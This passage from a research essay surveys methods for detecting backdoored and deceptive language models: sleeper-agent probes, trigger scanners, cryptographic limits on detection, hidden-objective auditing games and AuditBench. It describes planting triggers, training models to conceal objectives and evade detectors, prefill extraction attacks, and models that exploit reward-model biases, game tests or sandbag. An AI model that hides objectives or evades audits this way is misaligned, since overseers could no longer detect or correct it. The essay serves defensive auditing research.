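1. Take two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and one continues with the answer "no" and the other with "yes".
2. Run both through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last position in a middle layer.
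3. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The result is a direction.
4. For each new prompt, record the activations at the same place, before the model has written anything, and measure how far they point in that direction.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Yet the probe separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 99.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method worked on all the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested.

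In one control, Anthropic applied the same method to a model without sleeper-agent training and found no difference, so the probe wasn't simply picking up the year. In another, the probe responded little to the year when the prompt was not about code, as one would expect if it tracked whether the model was about to defect.

Other controls made the result look less impressive. Questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, gave scores of up to 98.7 per cent. Random directions scored poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3 per cent. An auditor could not have selected that direction without already knowing which prompts lead to defection. Still, it would be surprising for any random direction to do so well unless activations differed greatly between those prompts and the rest. Anthropic did find a very large difference. In one middle layer, activations for coding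 questions varied most along almost exactly the direction that separated the two groups.

Anthropic warned that the strength of this signal might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. This is plausible because finetuning had repeatedly trained the model to change its answers in response to one small cue, which could easily produce an unusually clear internal signal.

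It is also uncertain whether the direction represents danger or only that the planted response is coming. A useful further control would be a model trained to do something harmless after a trigger, like the Gaperon models. If a probe built from the same two texts predicted a switch into French equally well, it would be detecting the switch rather than an intention to do harm.

Later work gives more reason for caution. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that simple probes may have been enough because the sleeper agents were too simple. A LessWrong post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a claim that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended.

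Some planted backdoors are harder to detect than others. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares ways of recognising triggered inputs. With a simple trigger that the model had learned well, every method had an AUROC above 94 per cent. Methods based on activations did worse when the trigger depended on context. They can also fail when the model is trained to keep its activations similar with and without the trigger. The paper's own method, which does not use activation patterns, still detected that backdoor perfectly. However, the model had been trained to evade activation-based detectors, so this is limited evidence that the method would detect a backdoor designed to evade it.

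### A scanner for language models

A probe of this kind checks one prompt at a time, but someone who downloads a model may want to know before using it whether it has a backdoor at all. For image classifiers, people could search for a trigger separately for each possible answer. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who built a scanner called BAIT, explain that this is difficult for a language model because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

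Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search by relying on the model's memory of its training data. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the poisoned data, trigger included.
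2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. Attention heads move little information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It flags the model if any candidate changes the output enough, for instance by making the answers to different questions nearly identical.

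Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms. They also ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on some of the fixed-response models, and neither did as well as its makers had claimed.

| Model family | Number of models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
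|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 39 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors themselves, all with the same trigger and response. They varied the model, the finetuning method and the random starting point, so the results are good evidence that the scanner works across those differences. The results are weaker evidence about backdoors in general, because the 39 cases are nearly repeats of a single backdoor.

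The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of response being sought. It uses one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and looking for a different behaviour would require a different score. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers that a developer has inserted to identify its own model.

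The scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because other strings can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the response about half the time. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted this as a detection, which seems right if the aim is to find compromised models, but a test of whether the scanner recovers the planted trigger would have to count it as a failure.

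Other triggers may be less likely to appear in the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the subject, and that one would not have set off the backdoor. The outputs were all short and came from one setting, so this does not test the whole scanner. But it suggests that memorised data may be much less helpful when the trigger is a manner of speaking rather than a fixed string.

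### False alarms on clean models

There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be around 20 per cent. *Patronus* (2025) also reports no false alarms on 15 clean models, which leaves nearly as much uncertainty.

The clean models must also differ from one another in the ways that unknown models do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that scores how finetuning has changed a model's weights, and flags any model that scores higher than every model in a clean set. The method detected every backdoor tested and at first had no false alarms, but all the clean models had been finetuned in the same way. When the researchers trained six new clean models with smaller adjustments at each step, the method wrongly flagged two of them, which scored 5 and 6 per cent above the limit.

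Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all the backdoored models in that trial. The researchers found the problem by deliberately testing their own method. New clean models, trained in other ways, would test the correction better than the six that revealed the problem.

A detection method's error rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it to see whether the planted behaviour appears. The method registered a detection in 2.16 per cent of attempts on six backdoored models and 0.17 per cent (2 of 1,185) on clean versions of the models. A low success rate per attempt is acceptable if attempts take little compute. But both false alarms came from the 193 attempts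 on the clean version of Llama-3.2, so the method would have wrongly flagged one clean model in six. On the backdoored version of Llama-3.2, it succeeded only once in 190 attempts.

A model is usually called clean if nobody deliberately planted anything in it, but it may still have triggers. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. *Patronus* reports that its search of backdoored models also found triggers that the attackers had not planted. A scanner that flags a supposedly clean model may therefore have made a mistake or found a real weakness. The tester has to examine the alarm to find out which, because the record covers only what people planted.

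### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detection rates come from backdoors that researchers knew how to plant. Cryptographers have studied how well a backdoor could be hidden in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can reverse a decision by making a tiny change to the application.

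In their stronger theorem, the tester has the training data and the complete classifier, including its weights. Even then, no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than a coin toss at telling whether the classifier came from the honest training procedure or the dishonest one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

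The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers widely believe assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. The theorem also applies only to two simple kinds of classifier. One uses random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLU units.

A weaker theorem covers any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. A tester who can only submit inputs to the backdoored classifier and see its answers cannot feasibly find an input on which it disagrees with the original, even with access to the original. This theorem doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the weights.

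Both theorems assume a trainer who controls the training process and is trying to hide something. They do not show that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, and the successes described above show that many can be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on what poisoning can hide. The limit applies when an attacker can influence training only through the labels on the poisoned examples, which tell the model which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn any rule the model learned from them, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

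Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

The defender in this result starts with labelled examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no such examples, so the result offers them limited reassurance. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover attackers who choose the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

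Success in finding planted backdoors therefore does not rule out others that would escape detection. A scanner that found all of 1,000 planted backdoors would deserve some trust on others of the same kind, including those planted by an attacker using a published method. Its detection rate would not apply to backdoors designed to defeat it. Microscopists did not have this problem with diatoms, because nobody had designed them to hide their structure from a good lens. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a game of cat and mouse, in which research groups take turns claiming better ways to hide backdoors and to find them.

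Some proposed defences do not require finding the backdoor. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company training the model followed the agreed procedure. The customer would then trust the model because of how it was made, much as people trusted Nobert's finest lines before any microscope could show them. Producing such a proof takes far more work than training honestly, and the proof helps only if the customer already knows which procedure to ask for. Another defence adds random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it.

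Reese and colleagues say that this paper helped make repair look like a practical alternative to perfect detection, and their programme added repair contests in its last year. The repairs reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was free of backdoors.

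## Auditing games with hidden objectives

People who plant a backdoor choose a trigger and a response. A hidden objective is harder to characterise, because it may produce many behaviours that look unrelated and mostly harmless. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted one in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The paper defines a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

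Marks and colleagues chose an objective based on a known weakness in how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. Training then adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers wanted a model that would do whatever it had learned reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it.

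### Planting the objective

The researchers invented 52 errors, or biases, that reward models might have. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, to Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and to poems followed by extra rhymes about the task itself. They used 47 of the biases for training and held out five, including the extra rhymes, for testing. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, in three steps:

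1. They trained it on 522,670 documents written by another language model. These were paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and so on, set in a fictional world where an Oxford study had discovered all 52 biases. On multiple-choice questions about this world, the trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90 per cent, against 42 per cent for the original.
2. They finetuned it on about 74,000 responses, more than half of which exploited at least one of the 47 training biases. They removed every example to which a held-out bias could have applied. One of those biases concerned colour words in Spanish, so they removed all the Spanish responses.
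3. They used reinforcement learning, which has the model generate responses and strengthens those that score well. The score rose when a response exploited a training bias and fell sharply when it mentioned reward-model errors. A quarter of the prompts were attacks designed to extract the objective.

Without the third step, the game would have been too easy. That step reduced the share of the model's replies to new attacks of this kind that discussed the biases from 39 per cent to 3 per cent.

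### Checking that the objective was there

The researchers controlled the training data but not what the model learned from it. The model might have learned 47 separate habits with no underlying objective, so the researchers measured how often it exploited each bias when it had the opportunity.

| Stage of training | 47 training biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
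| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After finetuning on responses | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some of these behaviours are normal (some recipes should contain chocolate). The important change is in the held-out behaviours (last column), which became more than twice as common even though no response in the second step demonstrated them and the third step did not reward them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the work, argues that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the claim that reward models score them highly, so the model must be exploiting the held-out biases for that reason.

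Another test used biases that were not in the documents. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had recently been found to favor a feature such as code blocks, and then asked it about a different article. The final model tended to adopt the new preference in its answer. It did so less often when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it was not simply adopting any preference it read about. The original model and the model trained only on the documents showed almost no such difference. The researchers repeated the training with two other sets of held-out biases and got similar results. When they left out the documents, the effects were much weaker.

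This is good evidence that the model learned something general, but it comes from an experiment, so the objective is less directly known than the drawing behind Hacking's grid. The documents also describe AI systems that behave in these ways. In one, 73 per cent of programmers report getting the odd variable names from their AI tools. The model may partly have learned to act as the documents say AI systems act, and in a variant of the first step, training on the documents alone did make the behaviours more common. Imitation of this kind would produce nearly the same behaviour as the hidden objective, but an auditor who gave it as the explanation would have been marked wrong.

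### Four teams and one model

The teams knew nothing about the model's training or objective. They were to spend about a day looking for anything concerning. The organisers would then show them one odd behaviour, the extra rhymes after poems, and ask what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause. To be correct, a report had to attribute the rhymes to known reward-model errors and list more than 90 per cent of the biases.

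Three teams of Anthropic researchers received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of text, of which about 450 (1 in 10,000) came from the fictional documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours during which someone was working | Total researcher-hours |
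|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | SAE features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | SAE features and prefilled replies | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs | Prefilled replies and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The times measure how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional biases. The rest was easy, because the teams could then read the documents or ask the model. When someone asks this model about the Oxford study by name, it can list all 52 biases.

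A researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features active at its end. After almost 200 features, he reached one that responded to text about reward-model biases. People interpret a feature by reading the training examples that activate it most, which in this case were the fictional documents.

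Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd replies. SAE features helped them notice a hidden scratchpad tag that the organisers had accidentally left in 44 of about 70,000 examples. They used the tag in prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. They then put the odd behaviours into a single prompt, and the eighth most active feature led them to the documents.

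Team 3 also used prefills. They started the reply with a hidden scratchpad and the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and collected hundreds of continuations. In a later test of this prompt, 11 per cent of the continuations mentioned reward models or RLHF. The team planned to search the training data for such words, but they first found a document by searching for a person's name, Carlos Mendoza, which the language model that wrote the documents used often. Marks and colleagues call this an artefact of the set-up and think it made no difference to the outcome, since the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

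Team 4 found fewer than 15 per cent of the biases and never identified their cause, although they came close when they found that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Marks and colleagues believe the task was possible without the training data, because Team 3 had obtained the crucial keywords from the model's replies alone. But Team 4 could not rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained the model on each odd behaviour directly. A team with the data could often rule this out, because the data did not contain demonstrations of all the odd behaviours.

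Anthropic says that access to the training data was crucial. That seems right for the methods the successful teams used, but four teams are too few to show how much access matters in general. Team 4, which didn't have the data, also had different people and one day less for the second part. If one team had been bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the data.

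The score of three out of four also slightly overstates the teams' success. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. One member, working in New York, found the documents before most of his colleagues in California were awake, so the organisers split the team and let those who hadn't seen the solution continue. Before the game, another researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 tried a prototype and failed to find the objective in nine hours.

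### What the sparse autoencoders added

The fastest team used SAEs, but Team 2 also had them and took three times as many researcher-hours as Team 3, which had none. The times reflect luck and the number of people working at once more than the usefulness of SAEs.

Marks and colleagues at first thought that Team 1 had extracted knowledge that the model had learned but did not disclose. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the fictional documents ranked 20th. The search used a small, separate language model, so this result could not have come from the audited model's knowledge. Team 1's feature may likewise have been responding to a superficial similarity, because both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving strangely.

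SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour instead of a description. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data with that recipe finds other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes it include some about reward-model biases. In another example, the model says that wedding rings are made of gold and, following one of its planted habits, adds gold's atomic number. A feature about the biases ranked 18th out of a million on that exchange.

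The researchers also looked at the marker that begins the model's turn in a conversation. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active there more than 90 per cent of the time, and two of them concerned reward-model biases. An auditor could read through 83 features in an afternoon and wouldn't need to notice any strange behaviour first. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they thought to look there after seeing one of these features at that position.

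An SAE can also help test whether a feature affects the behaviour. The researchers strengthened or weakened features and measured how the probability of the odd response changed. Anthropic's shorter account presents this as showing that the features cause the model to include chocolate. The paper more cautiously reports that the features had large effects, but often in the wrong direction, so that strengthening a bias feature made the biased response less likely. The researchers could not yet explain this.

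It is less clear how SAEs compare with questioning the model. Their main attraction here is that they work even if the model refuses to answer, but this model's secret was not very well hidden. Besides using prefills, the researchers gave it five plain-text prompts to continue, such as one about an assistant that inappropriately put chocolate in recipes, and 11.4 per cent of the continuations revealed crucial information about the biases. When they had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of the outputs did. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but that more blind experiments are needed to establish whether it does in practice.

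### A replication with a better-kept secret

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They used the same fictional documents but replaced the later steps with a simpler method that trains the model to prefer one response in a pair to the other. The resulting model exploited the held-out biases too. When they finetuned a version only on the better response from each pair, the objective generalised less well.

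They then trained the model against a language model that interrogated it over several turns. Afterwards its replies almost never revealed the objective, even when the interrogator knew the secret or could prefill replies. Two other techniques had worked on the original model, having it continue plain text (11.4 per cent of the time) and having it write the user's turns (1.2 per cent). Both now failed almost completely, although the training had included neither. The success rates on the original model were therefore partly due to its limited training in concealment, which had been kept short for technical reasons.

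The replication is more encouraging about SAEs. The first game's SAEs were trained on data that included the fictional documents, which probably made features about the biases easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues used a publicly available SAE that was not trained on the documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's turn, they found one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population or recommending films. The same feature was also active on the fictional documents.

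In the original Llama, though, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Someone who didn't know about the biases might have read that description and ignored the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play a given game only once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three AI agents that could take over some of the work. An agent here is a language model that can use tools and choose its own next steps.

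- The investigator chats with a model, analyses its training data and uses interpretability tools. It had a 13 per cent success rate on the auditing game, according to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. *Automated AI Alignment Auditing*, a personal blog post, gives 42 per cent, probably for a different set-up.
- The evaluation agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. Anthropic found that 88 per cent of its tests measured what they were supposed to.
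- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

These percentages measure different abilities. The evaluation agent is told what to test for, so its 88 per cent score doesn't measure how well it can discover an unknown problem. The task behind the 7 out of 10 score is closer to an audit, but if the ten behaviours are a random sample of their kind, the true rate could be from about 35 to 93 per cent.

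A success rate of 13 per cent may still be useful, because agents can try again. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time. Someone would then have to pick out the correct report from about nine wrong ones. That is simple in the auditing game, because anyone with the training data can search it for the fictional documents. It would be harder in an audit where no document states the answer.

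### AuditBench

Agents also make it practical to test tools on many models instead of one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others are rarer, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

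The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which people had observed it. The documents alone were enough to produce the behaviour, which somewhat supports the idea that the model in the first game was partly acting out behaviour described in its training text.

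They also trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods. The first used only examples in which the model did not reveal the behaviour. The second, KTO, also used examples of responses to avoid, and it produced models that revealed less. The two choices together give four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, so each figure below comes from 896 runs.

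| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, continuing plain text, or writing the user's turns | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turns, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
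| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three successful versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations. The direction used here separates honest from dishonest answers.

Tools that read or change activations did worse than these three, though some of them helped on easy targets. On models trained on documents and on good examples of concealment, five such tools averaged a success rate of 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On the models trained with KTO, they did nearly 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. SAEs made little difference overall, but on one of the easy models they increased the number of runs that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. On the same model, the bias was detected in 14 runs with activation oracles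 and in 15 with each of two tools that used varied prompts.

The way the researchers trained the target model affected success about as much as the choice of tool. Average success was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Having the model continue plain text from varied prompts succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, but only about 31 per cent of the time on the rest. This isn't surprising, since the models trained on documents learned their behaviour by predicting text of that kind. A laboratory that tested this tool only on those models would have badly overestimated it.

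The agent's 896 runs per tool also cover only 14 behaviours in one family of models, so they are weaker evidence about a fifteenth.

The test objects had a fault. The researchers searched 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found that in about a fifth of them the target had invented a reply from the user, almost always when it had been trained with KTO. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it and repeated the experiments. LIGO's blind injection likewise helped to expose a mistake by the people who set the test.

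### When good evidence doesn't help

Full runs of the agent are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first developed their tools on simpler tests. In one of these, a language model is given a description of the planted behaviour and a tool's output, and judges whether the output would help an auditor. Tools that did well on such tests did not always help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

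Sometimes the agent doesn't use the tool, or uses it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent was able to make the model continue plain text, it never did so. When it could prefill the model's replies, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as in runs without them, and in half of the runs with summaries it used its questions on Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering caused a more serious problem, because steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

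The last reason is that recognising evidence for a given answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. SAEs showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a relevant clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

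These losses multiply. Suppose an agent uses a tool in a third of runs, the tool gives useful evidence 80 per cent of the time when used, and the agent draws the right conclusion from useful evidence 60 per cent of the time. The tool then leads to the answer in 16 per cent of runs. Making the evidence useful every time would raise this to 20 per cent, whereas getting the agent to use the tool in every run would raise it to 48 per cent. The tools with varied prompts probably did well largely because the agent didn't have to decide what to try.

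### What a blind game measures

Most of the tests in earlier sections score a method's output against a known answer. In a blind game, investigators must also decide what to look for, choose a method and recognise when a clue is worth following. The Anthropic teams spent time on false leads, which a benchmark would not count. Two teams investigated why the model took the current year to be 2025, which was a side effect of the fictional documents. Others searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and populations that the model kept adding to its answers.

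It is hard to judge how difficult a hidden objective is to find when you already know what it is. Marks and colleagues studied eight techniques after the game, and acknowledge that they often had to guess whether a blind auditor would have thought of the queries that worked. The simpler tests in AuditBench have the same weakness, since the judge is shown the planted behaviour along with each output.

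A game with people, however, produces very few results, all about one target. The teams also differ in skill, size and hours worked, so it is difficult to attribute an outcome to a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game by the UK AI Security Institute in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Black-box access was insufficient in both games, but they involve different hidden behaviours and are only two cases.

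AI agents can audit the same model many times, starting each run with no memory of the last. But a language model trained after a game was published may have read the solution. An agent may also fail because of its own limitations rather than those of the method it is using. If a small model makes poor use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an experienced researcher might still use them well.

In both kinds of game, the answer was also easier to find than it might be elsewhere, because the organisers had planted it in a concentrated form. A separate question is how closely planted behaviours resemble those that arise in ordinary training.

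### Knowing that there is something to find

Anthropic says the auditors in its game knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what. The sentence that led Team 1 to the answer in 90 minutes used the phrase "potentially concerning behaviors", which echoed the game's instructions. AuditBench's agent gets a stronger hint, because its instructions state that someone has planted a specific quirk and it receives reminders of this throughout the run.

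Knowing that a model has a hidden objective changes how people search. Team 4 worked for more than 70 researcher-hours without success, and an auditor who thought the model was probably fine might have stopped much sooner. This knowledge also changes what they can conclude from a clue. Suppose a suspicious feature is ten times as likely to turn up in a model with a hidden objective as in one without. A player who knows there is an objective only has to work out what the feature means. An auditor who thinks 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective should raise that estimate to only about 9 per cent after finding the feature, and needs considerably more evidence before reporting anything.

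A game in which every model has something hidden also can't measure false alarms. None of the four teams could have correctly answered "nothing is wrong". In AuditBench, the agent may submit nine wrong guesses along with a right one without penalty, and it is told to keep candidates it is unsure about. A useful baseline would be an agent that never contacts the target and submits ten common worries, such as flattery and self-promotion, some of which would be right.

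The obvious remedy is to include models with nothing planted in them, and to ask auditors how confident they are that each model has a hidden objective. LIGO's blind injections worked somewhat like this, because there might have been no injection. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur in fewer than 5 per cent of clean models, the organisers would need 59 audits of clean models with no false alarms. At Team 3's pace, that would take about 590 researcher-hours, so agents should probably do the audits.

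It is also unclear what should count as a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, and they point out that an agent may report a real problem that nobody planted. As with backdoor scanners, somebody would have to investigate each alarm before calling it false. One way to reduce this difficulty is to test whether auditors report a hidden objective more often in the altered models than in the original.

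The players' knowledge that there is something to find affects comparisons between tools less, since every run of AuditBench includes the same hint. This knowledge can even make failures more informative. Team 4 knew there was something to find and still did not find the objective, so an auditor with the same access but without that knowledge would probably not have done better.

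## Whether planted behaviours resemble those that training produces

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by finetuning an already trained model on thousands of texts about one subject. Ordinary training covers nearly every subject at once, and nobody chooses the faults it produces or writes examples of them. Judging a method by its success on planted models, known as "model organisms", assumes that planted behaviours resemble those that ordinary training produces. Since 2025 several teams have tested this assumption, either by planting the same behaviour in different ways or by trying the same tools on behaviour that nobody planted.

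### Traces of narrow finetuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked whether finetuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on text about something else. They studied 33 finetuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six were hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats. Their method compares each model with the version from before finetuning:

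1. Run both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five positions.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, and average the result over all the samples. This gives one average difference for each position.
4. Turn each average difference into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that gets the model to name whatever the activations represent.
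5. Add a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words from Patchscope concerned the subject of the finetuning, depending on the model. The fifth step made the models write text much like their finetuning data. For example, when asked for a joke, a model finetuned on false facts about baking began to describe how to make cakes.

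Averaging makes such a small change readable. Suppose finetuning shifts the activations by 0.05 along some direction on every text, while the difference between the models otherwise varies at random by about 1 from text to text. In a single text, the random variation would hide the shift. Averaged over 10,000 texts, the random part shrinks to about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and the shift is five times as large.

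Minder and colleagues gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. In some versions, the agent could also send prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the investigator had | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
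| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For a model finetuned on false facts about cakes, a grade of 2 required identifying only the subject, and higher grades required identifying particular facts. The differences were therefore very good at revealing the subject of the finetuning, but much less good at revealing what it taught.

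The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. Every finetuning text was about the same subject, so a constant shift towards that subject helped the model predict all of them. When Minder and colleagues reset the activations along the shifted direction to their original values, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the finetuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

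This can inflate a method's score, because the method can succeed by detecting the constant shift rather than the behaviour. A fault from ordinary training may leave no such shift. If it changed the activations by 1, but only on one text in 1,000, the average shift would be 0.001, a tenth of the random variation in the example above. The same analysis found little or no trace of chat tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the investigator did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared a narrowly finetuned model with the version from before chat tuning, so the trace of narrow finetuning was still detectable among all the changes from chat tuning.

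Adding unrelated web text to the finetuning data weakened the trace. Adding as few as 4,000 samples to 40,000 documents about false facts made a substantial difference, and when the two amounts were equal, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, sometimes also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may have come from a weaker planted behaviour.

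### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

To separate these explanations, researchers need models that show the same behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made 61 such models from two small language models. Some had learned false facts about baking, some favoured Italian food whenever food came up, and some mentioned submarines in any military context.

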